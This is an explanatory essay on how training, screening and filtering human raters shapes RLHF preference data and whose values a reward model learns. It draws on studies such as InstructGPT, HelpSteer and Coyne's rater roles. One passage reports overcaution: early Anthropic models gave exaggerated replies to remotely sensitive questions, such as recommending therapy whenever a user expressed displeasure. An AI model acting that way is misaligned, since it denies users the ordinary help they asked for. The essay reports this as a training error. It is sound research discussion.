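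If users have the same views as raters had before the guidelines, their chances of getting the answer they prefer are:

| | Before the guidelines | After the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer A (60% of users) | 60% | 95% |
| Users who prefer B (40% of users) | 40% | 5% |
| All users | 52% | 59% |

The average rises, so a developer who tracked only overall satisfaction would think the guidelines helped. But users who prefer B now almost never get it. If they mind getting the wrong answer more than one and a half times as much as the other users do, the guidelines make users worse off overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following randomly chosen people can lose almost all the benefit of the best compromise when a small group cares strongly and the majority leans slightly the other way. They did not generally find this pattern in the four sets of real preferences they examined.

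A trained system may also favour one answer more strongly than its raters do. Developers usually train it to maximise its reward minus a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If it was equally likely to give either answer before training, its odds of giving A afterwards are e^(reward gap / penalty weight). With a weight of 1, it gives A 60 and 95 percent of the time, the same percentages as in the example. With a weight of 0.5, these rise to 69 and 99.7 percent, so in the second case it almost never gives B.

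The larger gap also affects comparisons between answers that differ in other ways. Suppose the reward function adds 1 point for clear writing. Before the guidelines, a clear version of B scores higher than an unclear version of A, because the added point is more than A's lead of 0.41. After the guidelines, the unclear A scores 1.94 points higher than the clear B.

Training could increase the differences between users even if it only made each rater more consistent in their own views. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between chatbot answers, then calculated how well different systems would serve them. Ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than a system that chose at random, and the differences between people grew when the researchers assumed more consistent choices.

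### Surveying many beliefs or applying one

Developers might reasonably want either the 60 percent or the 95 percent, depending on what the data is for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to collect judgments about language. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as they would in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they apply one belief that the guidelines spell out. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive data, and a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive data.

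In prescriptive data, disagreement shows that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and developers can correct either problem. In descriptive data, disagreement may reflect a real difference in beliefs or a mistake, and there is no correct answer to check against. Descriptive data also requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population.

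Another advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that people can read them and object. If the developer in the poem example gives no guidelines, the system still learns to favour A, but nobody has to write that choice down or defend it. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of data collected without deciding between the two approaches, because such data is neither a proper survey of beliefs nor a consistent application of one.

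Researchers tested how much guidelines matter by randomly assigning 60 raters to three equal groups. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
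| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The correction matters because the raters used one label much more than the other, which makes chance agreement more likely. The first group's figures imply that its members would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance, so their agreement of 73.9 percent is not much better.

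The last two groups answered the same question, so the detailed guidelines must account for most of the difference between them. The short definition had little effect. Raters who read it disagreed about mostly the same posts as raters who gave their personal views, which suggests that they too relied on their own views.

The experiment did not ask raters with detailed guidelines whether they personally found the posts hateful. Because assignment was random, their views before reading the guidelines were probably about as varied as the first group's. Their 93.7 percent agreement shows how consistently people can apply guidelines, but not whether the guidelines changed anyone's views.

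### What principles leave to raters

Developers often give raters, or AI systems that stand in for raters, broad principles instead of detailed rules. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how much such principles leave undecided. For a given pair of answers, a list of principles can produce one of three results:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
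- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

The researchers applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", to two public datasets of safety comparisons, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They used the language model GPT-4o to label which answer, if any, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs of answers.

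Raters went against a consensus of the principles in 28.9 percent of such cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4 percent in the Peking University data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that seems too strong. The raters had not worked from these 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles favour, and the researchers acknowledge that even a single principle can be open to interpretation.

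When principles conflicted, the researchers could estimate which mattered most to raters. In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism ranked near the top, and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle took priority in every conflict. In the Peking University data, raters had also marked which answer was more helpful and which was safer. Their general preferences implied a different order of priority from their helpfulness judgments for 26 percent of pairs of principles, and from their safety judgments for 32 percent. The question a developer chooses to ask therefore influences how raters weigh the principles.

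When principles agree, teaching raters to follow them may only correct oversights. Training is riskier when principles conflict, as honesty and encouragement do in the poem example, because a lesson that ranks them decides which value matters more. The reward function will probably learn that ranking, since the reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on human choices differed from raters on only 14 to 21 percent of pairs of principles.

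### Trained and untrained raters compared

If training settles questions of values, it might bring raters closer to some social groups' views than to others'. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,000 AI-generated images from a public contest to get harmful images out of AI systems. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged whether each image was safe. The researchers then recruited 637 people, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to score how harmful the images were to themselves and to others.

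*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of this data, reports that for 25 percent of the images, most trained raters considered the image safe while the recruited raters considered it unsafe. The two groups disagreed most about images that reflected stereotypes and other social bias. Among ethnic groups, Latinx raters' scores matched the trained raters' verdicts least closely. Trained raters are not always more lenient than the public, however. In an earlier dataset of chatbot conversations, they were more likely than the public to call material unsafe.

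We can't attribute the 25 percent to training, for several reasons:

- The researchers did not know the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so the two sides may have differed in background as well as training.
- The trained raters chose between safe and unsafe, while the others used a five-point scale. The researchers also used whichever of each person's two harm scores was higher, which makes images look less safe.
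- The researchers preferred images that had divided the trained raters. All five trained raters had agreed on 78 percent of images in the full collection, but on only 42 percent of those in the study.

The differences between demographic groups were also modest. A randomly chosen woman had a 55 percent chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The equivalent figure for Black and White raters was 57 percent. Members of most groups agreed with one another only slightly more than with outsiders. Much of the disagreement is therefore within groups, and a developer could not preserve it just by training equal numbers of people from each group.

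Small differences can still change verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, like those a developer might use. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels drawn from everyone else would have passed.

Selection could reduce the variety within groups too. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a person's harm scores track severity, and suggests using it to choose raters from different groups. Nobody can observe true severity, so the method compares each person either with trained raters or with other members of the public. A developer who used the first comparison would tend to choose the members of each group whose judgments of harm already matched the guidelines, so the members of a panel that looked diverse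 might have much the same views.

Training doesn't always lead to high agreement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people, including psychologists, parents and adolescents, who identified manipulation and other forms of social influence in dialogues. Everyone received training at the start. After labelling about 175 dialogues over two weeks, each person relabelled the 30 they had begun with. Agreement about which techniques the dialogues contained hardly changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In some respects, experts and non-experts differed more by the end. Experts went from listing 2.3 consequences per dialogue to 3.3, while non-experts stayed at 2.5. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the initial training had already made people more alike.

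None of these studies directly measures how much training reduces differences between groups. Röttger and colleagues assigned guidelines at random but did not compare social groups, while Rastogi and colleagues compared them but did not assign the training.

### Preparation that increases disagreement

Preparing raters can also make their answers more varied. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to judge how harmful short posts about immigration, religion or gender were. Before they began, 60 of them read about a related dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants, and discussed their own experience of the subject with a chatbot. The chatbot turned each conversation into a short first-person account, which the person could reread while judging the posts. The other 44 judged the posts without this preparation.

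The researchers measured, in bits, how widely the answers to each post were spread over the five-point scale. The measure is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 if all five answers are equally common. It averaged 2.05 for people who had the conversation and 1.88 for the others, and was higher for the conversation group on 20 of the 30 posts. That group spent no less time on the posts, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the wider spread. The researchers had written the posts so that people's backgrounds would affect how they read them, and expect a smaller effect on ordinary material.

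The conversation also raised the average harm score from 2.78 to 3.12. Munir and colleagues accept that people may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, but argue that this would have made their answers more alike. However, people who feel encouraged to connect a post with their own lives will make different connections, so their answers could diverge even if they are trying to please the researchers. The study shows that preparing raters doesn't always make them agree, but we can't tell whether the conversation uncovered views that people already held or helped to create them.

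### Disagreement that is not about values

Some of the disagreement that training removes may not be worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to choose something. They recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. It contains some information about the rater's values but may change with the context.
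- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the task or the way the rater carried it out, such as careless reading. The remedy is to fix the task or screen raters.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values and stays fairly stable. They recommend training on these answers and preserving the differences between them.

To tell the four apart, they propose testing whether a rater answers consistently when the same item appears at different times, in different words or in a different order. They also suggest comparing a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. A rater who gives the same greeting very different scores probably has no attitude toward it, while one whose judgment depends on the wording may be constructing a preference.

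They classified 57 percent of the 44 inconsistent cases mentioned earlier as non-attitudes, 32 percent as constructed preferences, 9 percent as artifacts and 2 percent as genuine but unsettled preferences. In one case of a constructed preference, a rater gave 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

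These percentages depend heavily on the researchers' judgment, because they separated the first two categories mainly by asking whether the material gave anyone a reason to have a preference. Their other figures suggest that many answers are fairly stable. When raters scored two prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time.

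Even so, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed 18.6 percent of the majority verdicts on harmfulness. Inconsistent answers may have hidden the raters' real view. But the consistent raters were also stricter, and someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore have favoured strict or undiscriminating raters as well as thoughtful ones. A demographic check probably wouldn't reveal this, because age, politics and other personal characteristics explained little of the inconsistency.

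Consistency tests also can't detect raters who misunderstand the question in the same way every time. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of them, and so will a rater who has memorised a rule they disagree with.

Agreement between raters can hide mistakes in a similar way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under the same stressful conditions might all prefer answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. They have not yet tested this. If they are right, checks on agreement would miss the problem because everyone's judgments would shift in the same direction, as they would after a lesson that taught them to prefer longer answers.

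### What training could leave untouched

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This aim is harder to interpret if people form their preferences while answering. Ghafouri and colleagues point to research in which people chose differently depending on whether they read that a treatment had a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent death rate. One explanation for such findings is that people have many considerations in mind about an issue and answer according to the ones that stand out at the time.

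In the poem example, every rater might care about both honesty and encouragement but think of honesty first 60 percent of the time. Guidelines that remind them of honesty could raise this to 95 percent without overruling anyone. But the balance between the two would then come from the guidelines, when RLHF is supposed to learn it from people.

The aim could still have a weaker meaning: that training changes only how much attention raters pay to the considerations they already have, or that it leads to judgments they would accept after hearing the case for both sides. A lesson can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. If it makes raters focus so much on honesty that they later regret how they judged an answer to a grieving user, it meets only the first standard. Pointing out that false praise could lead the user to spend their savings on publishing the poem fails the first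 standard because it adds a consideration, but raters may well be glad to know about it.

Leaving raters untrained wouldn't avoid this problem, because the wording of the question and the order of the answers also affect which considerations come to mind.

### Telling clarified judgment from imposed judgment

The 60 percent in the poem example could mean that 60 percent of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or that every rater wavers and picks A 60 percent of the time. A developer can distinguish these cases by asking the same raters again before any training, after enough time that they don't simply remember their answers. Everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only 52 percent would in the second. If guidelines then produced 95 percent agreement, they would have overruled most of the raters who preferred B in the first case, but might only have helped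 people make up their minds in the second.

Developers could combine this with other tests:

| Test | Suggests clarified judgment | Suggests imposed judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each question twice before training | Most raters who change their answer had wavered | Many raters who change their answer had been consistent |
| After training, ask which answer the guidelines favour and which the rater prefers | The rater's own preference changes too | Only the answer about the guidelines changes |
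| Give some raters guidelines with the opposite priority | Raters accept one set much more readily | Raters follow both sets equally |
| Ask raters to explain their choices | They mention something they had missed or misread | They mention only the rule |
| Ask similar questions weeks later, without the guidelines | The change lasts | The earlier answers return |

No single test is decisive. A rater can be consistently mistaken about what an answer says, so changing a stable answer isn't always an imposition. A change that lasts may only be a habit, as in the bargaining experiments by Treiman and colleagues. Raters may also say they prefer whatever the guidelines favour because they think the developer wants to hear it. Using opposite guidelines is probably the most informative test. It serves the same purpose as the reversed rules in the experiments on axioms. If 95 percent of raters choose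 the honest answer under one set and 95 percent choose the encouraging answer under the other, the guidelines determined the result almost entirely.

To measure how much training reduces differences between social groups, a developer could randomly assign people within each group to receive the lesson or not, then ask everyone the same questions on the same scale. Suppose 70 percent of untrained people in one group prefer A, compared with 50 percent in another, but 95 percent of trained people in both groups choose it. The lesson has removed a 20-point difference. To find out whether this matters to users, the developer could train one system on the trained people's answers and another on the untrained people's, then ask new people from both groups, who have not seen the guidelines, which system they prefer.

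## What developers' documents show about shaping raters

Developers' papers contain few experiments on raters, but they record how developers choose and instruct raters and whose answers they discard. Each of these steps can make ratings more uniform before anyone fits a reward function to them.

### How OpenAI chose and instructed raters in 2022

One of the most detailed accounts concerns InstructGPT, a set of language models that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They assessed candidates in four ways:

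- How often the candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political.
- How often the candidate ranked answers in the same order as the researchers.
- How well the candidate replied to sensitive prompts, as scored by the researchers.
- Which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge.

The researchers looked for at least 75 percent agreement on the first two and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third. The thresholds were soft and the final choice was subjective, but a candidate who disagreed with the researchers on a third of the rankings would have struggled to get the job, whether they were careless or had a different idea of a good answer.

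The researchers trained the contractors at the start, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that this meant "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

The instructions also changed during the project. The researchers asked contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data. For the final evaluation, they asked the same team to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, except when one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. A contractor whose values hadn't changed could therefore have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages.

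InstructGPT sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question with one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly an unintended effect of telling contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They did not test this by leaving the instruction out for some contractors.

The researchers first asked contractors to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant or contained violent content.

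### Recent rating programmes

Developers often buy ratings from specialist companies. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert says the buyer and supplier first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. A typical contract then runs for about six weeks, with a new batch of ratings each week. The early weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to throw away more of those batches.

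Some raters receive much less preparation. According to a short course from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), raters commonly receive a PDF of instructions and start work immediately, without practice questions or feedback. Quality checks come afterwards. Röttger and colleagues found that written guidelines alone can have a large effect in work on hate speech, but raters who receive only guidelines don't get the feedback that helped in the research on job appraisals.

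Quality checks can remove a large share of the data. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset from NVIDIA, at least two people reviewed each rating, and the supplier removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. The supplier and the researchers excluded about half of all ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 for the initial ratings to 0.791 by the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

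*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the same series, uses a rule that can make a divided group look unanimous. Three to five people compare each pair of answers, and the researchers keep the three ratings that agree most. For example, if five people give +2, +2, +1, −2 and −2, where positive scores favour answer A and negative scores favour answer B, the researchers would keep +2, +2 and +1. The dataset would then omit the two people who prefer B.

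If even the three closest ratings are more than 2 points apart, the researchers drop the pair. They reason that such a large disagreement suggests the task was too subjective or raters missed something important. The rule treats both cases the same way, although only the second involves a mistake.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, guided their raters more closely. Language models first wrote a note about each pair of answers, giving the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer should contain and a guideline for judging that pair. Raters checked the note and followed the guideline. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code, but they made the final judgment themselves. They gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded those they could not decide.

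Fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the researchers, worked on this for about nine months. To find out which parts of the process helped, the researchers had the same raters judge three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of support. They then trained reward models on these judgments and averaged the models' scores on several standard tests.

| What raters had | Average test score | Gain over the starting model |
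|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The note as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full process, including search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full process clearly helped. The benefit of the note alone is less certain, because reward models trained on the three sets without this work already differed by up to 0.6 points. The largest gain came with the tools, which can show raters that a date is wrong or a program doesn't run. Raters can use that information without changing their values.

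But besides correcting facts, the guidelines also state what a good answer should contain. Liu and colleagues accept that this makes ratings more consistent but may miss minority preferences.

### Teaching a policy and teaching a preference model

In these examples, developers teach raters a shared standard for good answers or select raters who share one. Training raters to fit a preference model instead teaches them how to turn their own standard into a choice, for example by adding up the rewards within a segment. The published accounts of InstructGPT, Skywork-Reward-V2 and the HelpSteer datasets don't describe this kind of training, which is consistent with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' 2025 description of their approach as a new research direction.

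InstructGPT's handling of ties suggests that its designers did not plan the rating task around the logistic formula. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time and encouraged them on screen to mark answers of similar quality as tied, but dropped the ties before training the reward model. Under the formula, a tie is useful evidence that two scores are close, so they discarded information that suited it.

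Liu and colleagues come closer to fitting human judgments to the mathematics, but by editing the data rather than teaching raters to be more consistent. To reduce circular preferences, which the Bradley-Terry formula can't represent, they trained a separate reward model on verdicts that people had checked. They then screened millions of other pairs, keeping those whose recorded verdict agreed with this model and at least one other automated judge. For an experimental version, they also reversed the verdicts on some of the discarded pairs.

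Filtering can also make the data fit a preference model misleadingly well. In the HelpSteer3 example, three of five people prefer A, which implies a reward gap of 0.41, as in the poem example. After filtering, the three remaining people all prefer A, so their answers alone set no upper limit on the gap.

Developers of ordinary chatbots may have had little reason to teach raters a preference model, because partial return and regret rank single answers in the same order if the conversation ends after the answer. A developer could also have tried this kind of training without publishing it.

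### One question in three roles

Whether it is right to teach raters a policy depends on why the developer asked for their judgments. Coyne places InstructGPT's contractors in the first of the three roles introduced earlier, in which raters extend the designers' judgment to new cases. Anthropic's early work fits the second role, in which raters supply evidence. According to Coyne, the Anthropic researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter workers by agreement. In the third role, raters have authority as representatives of the public. Coyne's examples are research methods, including one that lets a system's user choose which groups decide and in what proportions.

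Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a five-day water fast. The chatbot gives a daily plan and a short warning to see a doctor. At first, 40 of 100 raters call the answer harmful. The company then teaches them its policy, which counts any plan for extreme dieting as harmful, and the number rises to 90.

If the raters' job is to record what the company would have decided itself, the lesson calibrates them. It corrected 50 of the 60 raters who had not applied the policy, and on this view the company can overrule the other ten.

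If raters are meant to supply evidence about whether a fasting plan is likely to injure people, what they are taught matters. A doctor who explains what fasting does to the body could make each rater more accurate, but teaching raters the company's verdict means their answers are no longer independent evidence. If 25 raters judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. If all 25 repeat the company's verdict, their answers provide no more evidence than that verdict alone.

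If the raters are instead meant to provide evidence of what the public considers harmful, the first result, 40 percent, is the finding, and the second mostly measures how well they learned the policy. Even the doctor's lesson would distort this evidence, because the public has not heard it.

If the raters have authority, the first result counts as a 60 to 40 vote that the answer is not harmful, and the company's lesson overrides it. The doctor could still speak to them before they vote, as an expert witness speaks to a jury. But Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their votes.

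Coyne's recommendations for each role show how much else depends on the choice:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the ratings | What to do when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers or with one another | Usually record one verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Compare raters with one another | Usually record one verdict |
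| Evidence about public views | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views | Use neither comparison | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Use neither comparison | Decide what would be fair |

A developer can't combine the first and last roles, because raters chosen for agreeing with the company lack the independence that would give them authority. Coyne also warns about companies that shape ratings to match their own views and then describe those ratings as independent evidence or a public decision. In the fasting example, the company might claim that 90 percent of people considered the plan harmful, making it appear to share responsibility for a rule it had written itself.

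### Splitting the task by dimension

One set of raters is unlikely to suit every question, so Coyne recommends splitting the task into dimensions and choosing a role for each. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone, because companies have a right to choose their products' style. Knowledgeable raters could supply evidence about whether a medication dose is correct, and a sample of the public could show whether people find a word offensive. Representatives could decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy.

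Some developers already ask raters to judge different qualities of an answer separately. The guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project that trains systems on both text and images, tell raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety, moral responsibility or efforts to discourage harm. With a separate safety score, developers can then distinguish an unhelpful answer from a useful but dangerous one, which they couldn't do from a single overall choice.

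Rating usefulness separately from safety may require raters to make a judgment they don't make in ordinary life. A detailed plan for a five-day fast may be useful to a healthy adult and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, so its usefulness depends partly on its safety. Raters who can't separate the two may each make a different guess about what the developer wants.

Developers who have raters judge dimensions separately also have to decide how much each dimension should count. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained Anthropic's system on both. Early versions gave exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that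 they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly solved the problem by including a larger share of prompts about helpfulness.

A fixed weight for each dimension may not be enough either. Suppose answer A scores 3 points higher than answer B for helpfulness and 1 point lower for safety. Under InstructGPT's evaluation instructions, raters might prefer A for a question about holiday plans and B for a question about medicine. No single pair of weights can produce both results, because the scores are the same.

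Coyne accepts that splitting the task leaves such conflicts unresolved, but points out that any method that produces a single reward has to weigh the dimensions somehow. The developer could choose the weights, ask experts which choice would prevent more injuries, or let representatives decide. Splitting the task at least makes clear that someone has to decide.

### What developers disclose

D'Alonzo and colleagues compare RLHF with survey research because developers collect and combine people's judgments, and with content moderation because the result determines what a system may say. They examined OpenAI's public technical reports, product documentation and system cards (which describe a model's testing and risks) from 2017 onwards. They also analysed RLHF practice more widely, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters.

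They conclude that RLHF falls short of the standards of survey research in several areas. One is construct validity, meaning whether a question measures what researchers want to know. InstructGPT's abandoned question about potential harm shows how difficult this can be. Another is defining the population that the answers should represent. Only 19 of InstructGPT's contractors answered a survey about their background. Of those, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors did not represent the people who would use the system.

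When a social media company publishes a content moderation rule against extreme dieting plans, users can object to it. If a company instead teaches this rule to raters and trains a chatbot on their answers, the rule affects what the chatbot will say, but users may never see it. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that such rules are deeply embedded in RLHF systems and hard to examine. They argue that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well a system serves people with different values.

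Lambert, who has worked on RLHF, also calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. The balance between human and AI ratings used to train the latest models is also unknown. The public datasets may therefore be a poor guide to how the largest developers treat their raters.

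### AI raters with written instructions

Developers increasingly use language models as raters. A developer can change an AI rater's instructions without retraining it, then have it judge the same answers again with no memory of the earlier instructions. This makes some experiments much easier than they would be with people, who may carry habits from one task to the next.

The three roles still apply, but different people may exercise judgment. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles. Coyne argues that designers extend their own judgment when they write the principles, while the model supplies a kind of evidence, drawn from its training text, about what the words mean. If a representative group of the public writes the principles instead, the model extends that group's judgment, so following the principles closely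 doesn't overrule the public.

Liu and colleagues tested how well AI raters could reproduce verdicts that people had already checked. In the most successful method, they gave the AI raters up to eight similar pairs, with the human verdicts, as examples. The table shows how often each method agreed with the original verdicts.

| Who judged the pairs again | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
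|---|---|---|
| AI raters alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI raters combined with human work | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar examples | 93% | 84% |

Before the researchers added the examples, combining AI raters with human work was only 1 point better on subjective questions than using people without AI tools. The examples came from the same collection of verdicts that served as the standard, so they may have taught the AI raters the original team's habits as well as good judgment. People without tools were also at a disadvantage, because the original team had used AI tools and AI-written guidelines. The results therefore measure only how well each method reproduced that team's verdicts.

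More detailed instructions don't always help AI raters. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model score answers to the same prompts in six ways, trained a chatbot on each set of scores using the same number of comparisons, and averaged each chatbot's results on five sets of tests.

| Instructions to the AI rater | Average result |
|---|---|
| Score one answer, with no guidelines | 43.45 |
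| Score two answers together, with no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two answers, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two answers, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

The simplest instructions worked best. Scoring answers one at a time accounted for most of the difference. Replacing general guidelines with detailed ones lowered the result by 0.9 points, and He and colleagues suggest that a checklist restricts the rater's judgment.

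This result doesn't mean that developers should stop giving guidelines. Language models wrote the detailed guidelines in this experiment, and those guidelines may have been poor. The tests also measured general abilities such as coding, reasoning and following instructions, rather than adherence to a particular company's policies. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse extreme dieting plans can't expect an AI rater to apply that policy unless the rater is told about it. Even the version without guidelines was not free of influence, because the AI rater had already learned from human text and earlier training what people tend to consider a good answer.

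In the experiment, the same rater judged the same material with and without guidelines, a comparison developers rarely make with people. But the results can't show how guidelines affect human raters, who may misunderstand them, resent them or gradually come to agree with them.

### The missing comparison group

None of these documents compares trained raters with similar people who received no training. The InstructGPT paper comes closest, because Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers who did not take the screening test. They wanted to see whether people who had not produced the training data would also like the system's answers. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened contractors.

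If screening had made the contractors more uniform, we would expect the opposite result. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the two groups may have judged answers of different difficulty. The second group was also trained, though not screened, so the figures can't show the effect of the instructions.

Liu and colleagues used the same trained raters in all three versions of the process they tested, so their results show the effect of extra support but not of the training itself. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) has a similar gap. Its researchers told raters to focus on the substance of answers and asked them to explain their choices. A language model then classified 90.1 percent of the explanations as mentioning qualities related to the guidelines, such as correctness and clarity, and only 5.9 percent as mentioning style. The researchers took this as a sign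 that their guidance had worked. But raters who know they should ignore style have a reason not to mention it, even if it influenced them, and we don't know what raters without the guidance would have written.

Testing the finished system on the same raters doesn't solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained raters on a task with written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. They warned that approval from raters at the same company would show that the system had learned to satisfy those raters, but not that the raters' judgments captured what mattered. In the fasting example, the 90 raters who had learned the company's policy would probably approve of a chatbot that refused to give the plan. The company could not learn from their approval whether the 60 people who first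 saw no harm in the plan had changed their minds.
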